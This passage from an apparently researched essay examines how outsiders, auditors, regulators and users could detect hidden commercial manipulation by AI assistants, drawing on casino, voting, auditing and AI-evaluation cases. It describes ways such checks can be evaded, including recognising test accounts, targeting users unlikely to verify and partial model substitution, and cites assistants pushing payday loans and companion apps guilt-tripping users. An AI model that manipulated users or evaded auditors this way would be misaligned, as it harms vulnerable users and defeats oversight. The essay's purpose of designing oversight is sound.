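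These figures also assume that the tester knows the normal rate is 5%, but AI assistants have no published rate equivalent to an advertised RTP. A provider could create one by keeping a random sample of users free of advertising influence and publishing how often each advertiser appears in the answers they receive. Someone would have to confirm that the provider had done this.

### Testing AI services from outside

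Most outside tests of AI services check whether a company is running the model it advertises, which is simpler than checking for secret manipulation. They use only the text of the answers, so the company does not have to cooperate.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers from a service with answers that the published model gives to the same prompts. For each pair of answers they count the positions at which both have the same token. They then calculate

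D = (average for two reference answers) + (average for two service answers) − 2 × (average for one of each)

If two answers from the same source agree at eight positions on average, but answers from different sources agree at only six, D is 8 + 8 − (2 × 6) = 4. To find out whether chance could explain this, the tester randomly reassigns the answers to the two sources many times and recalculates D each time.

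With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected rounded weights or a hidden watermark 77.4% of the time. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and it flagged 11 of them. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

In one experiment, they gave a model a little extra training on computer code, and the test detected the change more than half the time from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles. A provider that retrained its model to favour a sponsor might therefore leave traces in answers unrelated to the sponsor, but a hidden note about one user would leave no trace in other users' answers.

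Mixing models makes the test much weaker. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, by Cai and colleagues, found that when a provider used a rounded version of the model for only 20% of answers, the test flagged it about as often as it flagged an honest provider. Classifiers trained to distinguish the original model's text from the rounded version's were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking the model its name didn't detect rounding either, since rounding doesn't change the name and a system prompt can make the model give a false one.

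Newer tests detect swapped models more reliably. *KBF* (2026), which identifies models by the limits of their knowledge, caught all 155 substitutions it tried on 16 commercial services and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for partial substitution. It measures how surprising each answer would be to the advertised model:

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

Here s is −ln of the probability that the model gives to a token, and H and σ² are the mean and variance of s that the model would produce at that point. The test first adjusts the assumed temperature so that the whole batch looks as normal as possible, then counts the answers with z above 3.

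With 200 requests, *API-TAIL* detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and it falsely flagged each honest service at most 6.9% of the time. But it never detected the substitution in one setting, where the substitute was an older model from the same family running on its developer's own platform. When another company hosted that older model, the test detected the substitution 69% of the time.

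Unfortunately, the feature that makes *API-TAIL* fair to honest companies makes it a poor test for secret advertising. Many companies add a system prompt without mentioning it, so the test treats default system prompts as legitimate. And a sponsored answer need not look strange. When the model chooses between the Aurora (50%), the Bairro (30%) and the Castelo (20%), picking the Castelo gives

z = (1.61 − 1.03)/0.36 ≈ 1.6

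which is well below 3. A long sales pitch might stand out, but a single changed hotel name would not.

Outside tests have nevertheless found serious problems. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. They tested 24 models sold by three such services, and 11 failed an identity check. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a failed check does not show what the reseller intended, and that a service that passes once may later switch models.

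These tests work because the tester has a trusted copy of the model, or a trusted service, to compare with. For ChatGPT, the official service is the one being tested. Testers can compare its current answers with its earlier ones, which would reveal a change but not a bias that had been there from the start. They can also compare the answers that different users get.

### Test accounts with invented profiles

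A tester can run the matched test on the live service, using some accounts with weeks of chats about sleeping badly and others with chats about old trams. Because the tester no longer assumes a known rate of 5%, both groups have to be larger. Detecting a difference between 5% and 15% takes about 140 answers from each group.

Those answers should come from many accounts. If the provider targets only some poor sleepers, 140 answers from one account show little beyond how it treats that account. Running 280 convincing accounts for weeks is a lot of work, but software can do most of it.

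A provider might recognise the test accounts and avoid manipulating them. Uber did something similar with city officials. In 2017 The New York Times reported that the company had used a program called Greyball to identify officials who were trying to catch its drivers operating illegally. Uber looked for signs such as credit cards linked to police credit unions and frequent use of the app near government offices. It then showed the officials a fake version of the app, with cars that did not exist.

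An AI provider has similar information. It could identify testers by looking for new accounts that share a payment card or internet address, or for the same question arriving from many accounts in one week. It could also give testers honest answers without trying to identify them. If its software manipulates people only after months of conversation, a three-week-old account will get honest answers however convincing its profile is.

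Testers can make themselves harder to recognise by using ordinary home connections, varying the questions and spreading them over months. They can also combine their results in a way that allows for some questions being recognised. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) assumes that a dishonest reseller may send the test questions it recognises to the genuine model, so only a few questions may expose the reseller. It therefore gives great weight to the strongest individual results. Suppose 19 questions show nothing unusual, each with a p-value (the probability of a result at least that extreme by chance) of 0.5, and one has a p-value of 0.0001. The combined p-value is 0.002, which is still strong evidence. The average of the 20 p-values is 0.475, which would suggest that nothing was wrong.

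This doesn't help if the provider recognises the accounts themselves, because it then answers every question from them honestly. Cryptographic spot checks with an auditor's own questions have the same weakness.

### Donated chat logs

Real users can avoid the problem by giving researchers copies of past conversations. They were ordinary customers at the time, so the provider could not have identified them as testers and refrained from manipulating them. Marco Johnson, likewise, asked for his hand history only after the tournament. Donors who sign up first and then install a program to record their chats lose this advantage, because the provider might detect the program.

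If the logs are genuine, they also show manipulation that nobody thought to simulate, but researchers need a lot of them. If each donor has asked for two hotel recommendations and 1% of users are targeted, a random sample needs about 2,700 donors to include 27 targeted ones. Their 54 answers would be just enough for the direct test. Researchers would need far fewer donors if they recruited through sleep clinics and poor sleepers were in fact the target.

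Donors also differ in ways that an experiment would control. Poor sleepers might ask for quiet hotels more often, and the Castelo might advertise itself as quiet on its website. Researchers can limit the comparison to people who asked similar questions in the same week, though this leaves fewer answers. They can't remove every difference, so they should treat a suspicious pattern in donated logs as a reason to run a matched test.

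The logs may also be incomplete, because a provider that supplies the export could leave out an awkward answer, much as Absolute Poker deleted records. A copy the user's device saved at the time, or a signed record of each answer, is better evidence. Privacy is the other obstacle, since the conversations that would reveal exploitation are often about debt, illness or loneliness, and few people want strangers to read them. Researchers could offer a program that runs on the donor's device and sends back only the question's topic, the brands in the answer and whether the donor had mentioned a particular worry.

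### What the numbers can establish

A large, repeated difference between matched users is strong evidence that the service treats them differently, but it doesn't show who is responsible. Witteles said of the poker case that the players knew there was cheating before they knew who had done it, and it took internet addresses and account records to connect the games to insiders. If poor sleepers keep getting the Castelo, the hotel may have paid the provider to recommend it to them, or it may have written web pages that influence the assistant's recommendations. The users are worse off in both cases, but the provider is secretly manipulating them only in the first.

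A result that shows no difference sets a limit on the average harm. Suppose researchers compare 14,600 answers from users exposed to advertising with 14,600 from users who are not, and the sponsor appears in 5% of both. They can be 95% confident that advertising raised the sponsor's share by no more than about half a percentage point on average. But if the provider targets a fraction f of the exposed users and raises the sponsor's share among them by d, the average increase is f × d. Half a point could therefore mean ten points for one user in 20, or 50 points for one in 100, which is a million people at a service with 100 million users.

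Halving the limit would take four times as many answers, or about 58,000 in each group. The lower limit still would not rule out a 50-point increase for half a million people.

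## Inspection by auditors, regulators and courts

In November 2020, video game players filed a class action accusing Electronic Arts (EA) of secretly making its sports games harder to get players to spend more. Like users who suspect an AI assistant of secretly manipulating them, the players could not see the software at work, and the company had a financial motive. Statistics did not settle the dispute, but the players dropped the case after EA let them question its engineers.

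### The lawsuit against Electronic Arts

In Ultimate Team, a mode in EA's FIFA, Madden and NHL games, people assemble teams of athletes and play matches. They can buy "player packs" of randomly picked athletes. EA also owned a patent on Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment, a technique that changes a game's difficulty during play. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *'Dynamic Difficulty' loot box lawsuit against EA dropped*, EA said the technique was meant to keep players from getting bored or frustrated.

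The plaintiffs believed that EA used the technique to make athletes perform worse than their displayed abilities. Their complaint, quoted in PC Gamer's *FIFA 'dynamic difficulty' lawsuit dropped after plaintiffs talk to EA's engineers*, called this "a self-perpetuating cycle" in which people who thought their team was weak would buy more packs to improve it.

EA denied the allegation, and the plaintiffs voluntarily dismissed the case in a California federal court on 11 February 2021, according to Forbes-Calvin's *'Dynamic Difficulty' class-action lawsuit against EA dropped*. EA's *Fair Play & Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* says that the company gave the plaintiffs "detailed technical information and access to speak with our engineers", and that all of this confirmed its denial.

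The plaintiffs gave up a claim that might have earned them money, so what they learned probably convinced them that they were wrong, or at least that they would lose. That is evidence in EA's favour. But the public account of what they learned comes from EA and doesn't mention source code, match records or an outside expert. Plaintiffs also drop cases for other reasons, such as cost, and no court ruled on whether the allegation was true.

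Other players could verify almost nothing. They did not get the technical information, and they could not check that the program the engineers described was the one running on EA's servers, or that the next update would not change it. They would have learned much more if an expert for the plaintiffs had published a short report with a hash of the version examined and a list of the files read.

EA's denial covered the difficulty of matches but not the odds in the packs, and the company still faced two other class actions over those odds. An AI provider could likewise open its answers to inspection but not its marketing.

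### What an inspector could examine

An inspector inside an AI company could read records that never reach a user's screen:

| Record | Question to ask | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Training objectives | Did clicks, purchases or time in the app count as success? | Conduct |
| Experiment records | Which versions did the provider try on users, and why did it keep the winner? | Conduct, same system |
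| Profile data flows | Which programs read the notes about a user? | Full input |
| Ranking rules | Do advertisers' bids or estimates of income move pages up? | Same system, full input |
| Generation logs | How many replies did the servers write for each one delivered? | Honest draw |
| Advertising contracts | What exactly did the advertiser buy? | Any of the four, depending on the answer |

The experiment records may be the most useful. Online companies routinely give two versions of a product to random groups of users and keep the one that scores better. Suppose version B of an assistant raises spending with advertisers by 2%. Its advice may have improved, or it may have learned to exploit people's worries. The records would show which figures the managers looked at before they chose B, and the inspector could run the matched test with poor sleepers and tram lovers on both versions.

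Such records might also supply the baseline that outside testers lack. Companies that sell advertising often keep a small share of users free of ads to measure how many users the ads drive away. An AI provider that did this for 1% of its 100 million users would already have a comparison group of a million people for testing answer independence.

Contracts are weaker evidence than model tests of how the model behaves, but better evidence of the provider's motives. A hotel that pays for clicks on a labelled ad is buying something OpenAI openly sells. But if the Castelo paid OpenAI a bonus each time the hotel appeared in an answer, that term would contradict answer independence, and auditors could establish this without testing any replies.

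The inspector must be the one who chooses what to examine, because a company that selects the documents can leave out damaging ones, and even an honest selection includes only what its staff thought relevant. It would be better to let the inspector search internal systems directly and draw a random sample of past product launches. Attestation could then show that the findings apply to the live service.

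Courts can compel companies to hand over records and punish them for destroying evidence. But they usually act only after somebody has sued, and confidentiality orders often keep the most informative documents from anyone outside the case.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who hopes the company will hire them again next year has less reason to look hard than the plaintiffs against EA had. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat to measure how much this matters.

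Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to hire a certified auditor, who measured their emissions in three seasons of the year and reported to the regulator. As safeguards, audit teams needed recertification every two years and could take on at most 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and auditors could lose their certificate for a false report. Despite these safeguards, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit when a proper one at a textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

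The experiment covered 473 plants. Chance decided which 233 of them moved to a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning the plant.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

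Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported emissions below the legal limit, often only just below it. The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. It also reduced the plants' average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions.

Some audit firms, 15 of 34 in the second year, worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found that they were more truthful under the new one, so the problem was not simply that some auditors were dishonest.

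The experiment can't show which of the four changes caused the effect, because every plant in the new system got all four. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay without repeat readings would leave room for bribes, repeat readings alone would not stop plants from preferring lenient auditors, and random assignment at too low a fee would not cover the cost of the measurements. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

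Even so, the finding is relevant to British test houses, since each games company picks its own from the regulator's list. The Gujarat data don't show that test houses file false reports, and test houses would run a greater risk by doing so, because a game's actual RTP would later contradict a false certificate. If a laboratory falsely certified an AI's good conduct, no comparable figure would contradict it. If the provider also chose the laboratory, users would have little to rely on besides the laboratory's reputation.

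In an AI version of the reform, providers could pay into a common fund, a regulator could choose the laboratory at random, and a second laboratory could repeat a fifth of the tests. If the first laboratory invented five results, there would be a 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% chance that the second would repeat at least one of them. The repeats would also be more exact than in Gujarat, because both laboratories could test an identical model with the same hash. In Gujarat, the typical second reading came ten days after the first, and the factory's emissions could have changed in between.

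Repeating the tests at a second laboratory exposes invented results, but not a gap that both laboratories share, such as forgetting to ask about debt. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman to secretly change something and see whether the inspector reports it. To check for such gaps, a regulator could train a copy of the assistant to push loans on people who mention debt, then give it to the laboratory without revealing the change. If the laboratory passed that copy, its other clean reports would deserve little trust.

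The lottery would work less well if only three or four laboratories had the necessary skill and all of them hoped to sell other services to the same providers.

### METR's access to Anthropic

In the deepest recent inspection of an AI company by outsiders, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, not whether Anthropic was manipulating users. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

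The terms of METR's reviews of Anthropic improved during the year. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based on a single internal document. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it did not redact anything. For the later study, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers about the redactions and whether a conclusion depended on the missing material.

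The access revealed a discrepancy that no outsider could have found. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In an unpublished version, the company was less certain and considered a factor above two plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the figures in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. An inspector looking for manipulation could similarly compare a provider's promise about advertising with what its managers tell one another.

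The main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Readers could check much less than the evaluators could, because Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. The report disclosed the redactions and included a table of the important evidence the evaluators could and could not discuss, so readers at least knew where the gaps were.

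A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December but accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity might justify keeping the material from the public but did not rule out showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for it by 11 December.

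An inspection for manipulation would need less secrecy. A competitor couldn't train a better model by learning that an assistant names advertisers in 5.0% of answers with ads and 5.1% without, or that the ranking program never reads users' profiles. Advertising contracts are more sensitive, but an inspector could describe the relevant clauses without disclosing prices. Before the work begins, the provider and the inspector should agree on which results to publish. Otherwise, the provider could wait to see the results and redact embarrassing ones by claiming they are confidential.

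### What the law bans and who checks

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since 2 February 2025. Article 5 covers systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. In both cases, the system must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, and must cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban can therefore apply even if the provider did not intend the distortion.

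The harm condition excludes much of what users might object to. The Lisbon traveller who overpays by €60 for a hotel room has probably not suffered significant harm, and sleeping badly before an interview is not obviously a disability. An assistant that pushes payday loans on people in financial distress, as the models did when researchers told them to promote lenders, would be a much clearer case.

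National authorities enforce the ban. The European Commission's AI Office can also supervise an assistant when the same company made both the model and the product, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Under EU product law, such authorities can demand technical documents, inspect premises without notice and obtain products under a cover identity, which for a chatbot could mean opening accounts as ordinary customers. The Act does not require a routine public report on whether an assistant complies with the ban, so users may hear nothing unless an authority finds a violation.

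The Digital Services Act, another EU law, requires companies to publish more. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. OpenAI reported about 120 million such users for ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2025. Designating ChatGPT as a search engine would not necessarily cover conversations in which it doesn't search the web.

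Designated services must assess the risks they create and undergo an independent audit at least once a year. They may remove confidential passages from the audit report they publish, but the Commission and the national regulator get the complete version, which is roughly what Byrne was asking Anthropic for. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data to study these risks. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data and for defects in its public archive of ads.

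The main weakness is that the company chooses and pays its own auditor, although the fee can't depend on the result and no auditor may stay longer than ten years. In Gujarat the limit was three years, and auditors' reports were still often false. The audits also mainly examine whether a company has met its duties under the Act, such as assessing risks properly, rather than testing thousands of answers for exploitation.

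American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human, and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules and adds protections for minors. An early version of the bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep chatting, and required regular outside audits, but legislators removed both provisions.

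Washington State went further in 2026 with a law that applies from January 2027. For minors, it targets manipulative techniques meant to prolong an emotional relationship, including expressions of loneliness or guilt when the user wants to leave. Five of the six companion apps in the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues pressured departing users, so the rule addresses a real practice. A regulator could test for it cheaply.

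| Law | Who checks | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | National authorities and the AI Office | No routine report |
| Digital Services Act | An auditor paid by the service, the Commission, national regulators and vetted researchers | Risk assessments and audit reports, with redactions |
| New York | The state's attorney general | No routine report |
| California SB 243 | Users who sue, and from July 2027 a state office that receives annual reports | The suicide procedure and data from the annual reports |
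| Washington State | The attorney general and users who sue | The suicide procedure |

None of these laws requires a provider to prove that its assistant's ordinary advice is free of hidden commercial influence. Other laws may still help users after manipulation has occurred. The recovering addict in *RTM v Bonne Terre*, for example, relied on data protection law to challenge a gambling company's profiling.

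### Proposals for standing AI auditors

An annual audit can't keep up with a provider that changes its system prompt every week. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's staff had begun such work, and that companies had pledged in a White House accord to use outside auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received workspace and company equipment.

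In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them, which Gyges thinks would disqualify many accountants from an audit. METR is also small, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, whereas a bank can't withdraw its supervisor's access.

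The point about authority seems right to me as stated by Gyges, and no amount of goodwill fixes it.

The complaint about social ties is harder to weigh. METR publicly contradicted the company it was evaluating on the early warning threshold and disclosed the redactions, which an evaluator beholden to the company would have had reason to avoid. Gyges wrote before either report came out. A law that guaranteed the auditors' access, paid them from a common fund and rotated them among companies would address most of the objection.

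Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, but "we do not manipulate users" is also hard to verify or refute cleanly. A standing auditor could more easily check narrower claims, such as that no program with access to advertisers' bids can write to the model's input. The auditor could check this claim every day, mostly with software, and spend the rest of the time on experiments and training objectives, where judgment matters more.

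### Penalties, licences and whistleblowers

An inspection deters a company only if a bad result costs it something. The AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the ban on manipulation. Suppose a provider with a turnover of €20 billion earns an extra €200 million a year from hidden sponsorship that breaches the ban, and continues for three years. It gains €600 million and risks a fine of €1.4 billion. If the fine is the only cost, cheating loses money on average once the chance of paying it exceeds

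600 / 1,400 ≈ 43%

Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine, so the detection rate needed to deter cheating would be higher in practice. With a fine of €500 million, cheating would be profitable even if the regulator caught the provider every time.

In the United States, a false promise of answer independence could count as a deceptive business practice. The Federal Trade Commission often can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain a binding order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. The order required regular outside assessments, for which Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC. In 2017 PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively, although the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had by then obtained data on tens of millions of users.

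A licence gives a regulator a quicker threat, because a casino without one must stop trading. The threat depends on the regulator's willingness to withdraw the licence, and UltimateBet kept its licence after years of insider cheating. AI assistants in Europe don't need a licence to operate, but authorities can sometimes get a service suspended. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks until it had made changes.

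Employees may be the likeliest people to expose a secret scheme, since somebody has to sell the hidden sponsorship and somebody has to build it. Suppose each person who knows has a 5% chance of reporting it within three years, independently of the others. With 11 such people, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 43%

and with 30 it is about 79%. A company can lower these odds by dividing the work so that few people understand it. An engineer who adds a "partner relevance" score to the ranking program may never learn what the partners paid for.

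Legal protection makes reporting less risky. Since August 2026, EU rules that protect whistleblowers from retaliation have explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office runs a channel for confidential reports. California's SB 53 protects some employees of leading AI developers, but mainly when they report catastrophic dangers. An employee who revealed biased hotel advice might have to rely on other laws. Contracts can discourage people from speaking out. In 2024 OpenAI released former employees from agreements not to criticise the company, after the terms became public and caused an outcry.

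Rewarding whistleblowers could also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in larger cases. At 10%, a fine of €1.4 billion would bring the informant €140 million, enough to outweigh a ruined career. Such rewards would also attract false accusations, giving providers another reason to keep signed records that can clear them.

Even without legislation, a provider could make its promise expensive to break by writing answer independence into its contract with users and agreeing to pay each affected person €100 if an auditor it did not choose finds a violation. For a million users, that comes to €100 million, which the provider could deposit with a bank in advance. The contract would have to define a violation precisely enough for the auditor to decide whether one occurred, for instance as an increase of more than one percentage point in how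 often advertisers appear in answers.

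## Whether users check and understand the proofs

A provably fair casino leaves the final check to its players, who have to save a hash, wait for the seed and repeat the calculation. Users would have to do similar work to check signed records of AI answers. How well such proofs protect users depends on how many users check them and on whether the provider can guess which ones will.

### What gamblers do and believe

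Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of how many players verify their bets. Value the Markets' *Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Crypto Gambling*, a promotional article, says 92% never do, citing a 2023 survey of 2,100 people that does not appear to be public. Knox, reporting on a study funded by the crypto casino Moonbet, writes that 68% of players think provably fair algorithms make regulation more credible. Both figures come from sources with a commercial interest. Casinos could produce better figures, since their servers record who requests old seeds and who opens the checking page, though not who runs a checking program on their own computer.

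There is better evidence on what gamblers believe about fairness in general. In the Gambling Commission's *Initial findings from new data on consumer trust* (2026), only 8% of 12,194 British gamblers agreed that games and machines are "fair and free of errors", and 70% disagreed, which would include anyone who thinks the games are honest but occasionally faulty. Yet 48% agreed that a regulator holds companies to account. ENV Media's *Fair Play*, an industry survey of 617 Brazilian adults, found that 74% did not know how the fairness of casino games is controlled, and 39% thought casinos always manipulate them. Laboratory certificates evidently haven't reassured most of the people they are meant for.

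Neither survey covered what players think "provably fair" means. Players could easily misunderstand the term, because it usually applies only to a casino's own games, according to Blask, a company that sells gambling data. Slots from outside studios on the same site may use an ordinary certified random number generator that players can't check.

### Security codes and printed ballots

Researchers have measured user checks more carefully in encrypted messaging. Apps such as WhatsApp and Signal encrypt messages so that only the two people in a chat can read them, but the company's server hands out the encryption keys. A dishonest server could give each person a false key and read everything. To rule this out, the two people can compare a security code, in person or over another channel.

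Few users complete the comparison successfully. *Automatic Detection of Fake Key Attacks in Secure Messaging* (2022) summarises a laboratory study in which Herzberg and Leibowitz told participants about the risks in general terms, and only 13% then succeeded. In another study, the success rate was 14%. According to *Sounds Good?* (2024), people almost never try the comparison outside the laboratory, and most don't realise that skipping it leaves them less protected than they expect.

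Checking a ballot should be easier, because voters know whom they chose. For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up mock polling places in two public libraries in Michigan. The 241 participants voted on touch-screen machines that the researchers had programmed to print one contest incorrectly on every paper ballot. Of the 91 people who got no reminder to check the ballot, 40% looked at it for at least two seconds and 6.6% told a poll worker about the error.

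A sign asking people to check made no difference, and 11 of the 30 people in that group didn't notice it. Spoken reminders after printing raised reporting to 14%. Reporting was highest, at 86%, in a group of 21 people who carried a list of candidates to vote for and were asked by a poll worker whether they had reviewed each selection.

Voters in real elections don't seem to check their ballots much more carefully. Princeton CITP's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* describes a polling place where DeMillo, Kadel and Marks observed that half the voters didn't look at their printed ballots. The other half looked for an average of 3.9 seconds, or about a fifth of a second for each of the 18 contests.

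On the other hand, *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum et al., 2022) reports only four mistakes in 1,440 contests when people were required to compare their ballots with the list they had voted from. So people are good at this task when they have to do it. The Lisbon traveller can't make such a comparison without knowing which hotel an honest assistant would have recommended, so somebody has to check the record behind the answer instead.

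### When a few checkers protect everyone

Low rates of checking need not be fatal. Suppose 1% of users check their answers and a provider cheats 500 users picked at random. The chance that none of the 500 checks is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

| Share of users who check | 10 users cheated | 500 users cheated | 5,000 users cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
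| 10% | 35% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The table gives the provider's chance of escaping detection, on the optimistic assumption that everyone who checks notices the problem and reports it. In the library experiment, only about one in six of the people who looked at their ballots without being prompted reported the error. If users who check AI answers reported problems at the same rate, the provider's chance of escaping with 500 victims would rise from 0.7% to 43%.

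Other people also have to believe the report. A voter can't prove which name they touched, so officials can't tell whether the machine was rigged or the voter forgot. Some participants in the experiment blamed themselves. Bernhard and colleagues calculate that if voters reported 6.6% of errors, machines could reverse an election with a 0.5% margin while fewer than one voter in 5,000 complained. Cryptographic evidence is much more convincing to others. If a casino reveals a seed that doesn't match its hash, anyone with a saved and signed copy of the hash can prove it. A provider's signature on a false record is equally strong evidence, so one careful user may be enough to expose the provider.

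One checker can do even more when all users share what is being checked. In a crash game, where everyone bets on the same rising multiplier, an outsider can test the results for all players. Dubach (2026), in *The Online Gambling Fairness Paradox*, recorded 20,038 consecutive rounds of one game and estimated a return to player of 97.45%, close to the advertised 97%. The sample was too small to exclude subtle cheating. At multipliers of ten and above, for example, the casino could have cut players' chances by several percent without much risk of detection. A complete set of seeds would have shown whether the casino had cheated, with far less data.

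A public log of AI software has the same advantage, because a researcher who finds a manipulative release finds it on behalf of every user. But when one person successfully checks the record of their own answer, other users learn little about theirs unless the provider picks its victims at random.

### When the provider can guess who checks

A provider that knows who checks can cheat only the others, and it will escape every time. Even a rough guess helps. If it can find a group in which one person in 10,000 checks, it can cheat 500 of them and escape with a probability of

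0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

In the casino scheme, players who type in their own client seed probably understand what it is for, and the casino can see that they have done it. It could reserve its unfavourable server seeds for players who keep the default. Typing in a seed would then protect the players who did it, but no one else.

Bernhard and colleagues warn that a voting machine could similarly single out people who use large text or leave contests blank. An AI provider would know far more about each user. It could see that one user has asked the assistant how hashes work and that another writes about debts at three in the morning. The second user is less likely to audit anything and is also a better target for exploitative personalisation. Checks by the 1% of users who run them could therefore do almost nothing for the people who most need protection.

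The most obvious remedy is for the user's software to check every time. Apple's phones already do this before sending a request. For messaging, *Automatic Detection of Fake Key Attacks in Secure Messaging* recommends that software verify the keys. One method it names is key transparency, in which apps consult a public log of everyone's keys. If the check comes with the phone or browser and is on by default, nearly everyone checks, and the provider has few unchecked users to single out. An optional browser extension would be much weaker, particularly if the provider could detect who had it.

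When a check fails, the software should refuse to send the message. A small warning would probably have as little effect as the sign in the library. But automatic refusal requires a very low rate of false alarms. At 100 million requests a day, even one false alarm per million would wrongly block 100 requests daily, and people who see too many false alarms will look for a way to turn the check off.

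Some proofs take too much computation to make for every answer. The provider can instead commit to all its answers, after which the user's device demands proofs for a few chosen at random. The provider then can't use what it knows about users' habits to predict which answers will be checked. If a user receives only a few altered answers, spot checks will still probably miss them. Devices should therefore send failed proofs to a public register, so that one user's discovery can warn the others.

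### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

Most people will only ever see a badge, not a proof or a log entry, and badges have a poor record online. TRUSTe was the best-known issuer of privacy seals for websites in the early 2000s. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites that had its seal with about half a million popular sites that did not. The comparison used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software signed up to websites with fresh email addresses to measure how much junk mail arrived, and installed their downloads to check for spyware.

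| | Certified sites | Untrustworthy among certified | Untrustworthy among uncertified |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

A seal is good news about a website only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

TRUSTe's seal, by contrast, was more common among untrustworthy sites than trustworthy ones. About 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had it, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

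Edelman's explanation is that untrustworthy sites had more to gain from a seal and could get one easily. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments and charged them up to $7,999 a year. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. BBBOnLine, a rival scheme, examined applicants more thoroughly and seems to have done better, but it had only three untrustworthy sites among its members, so the difference could be chance. Its reviews were slow, and it eventually closed its privacy seal to new applicants.

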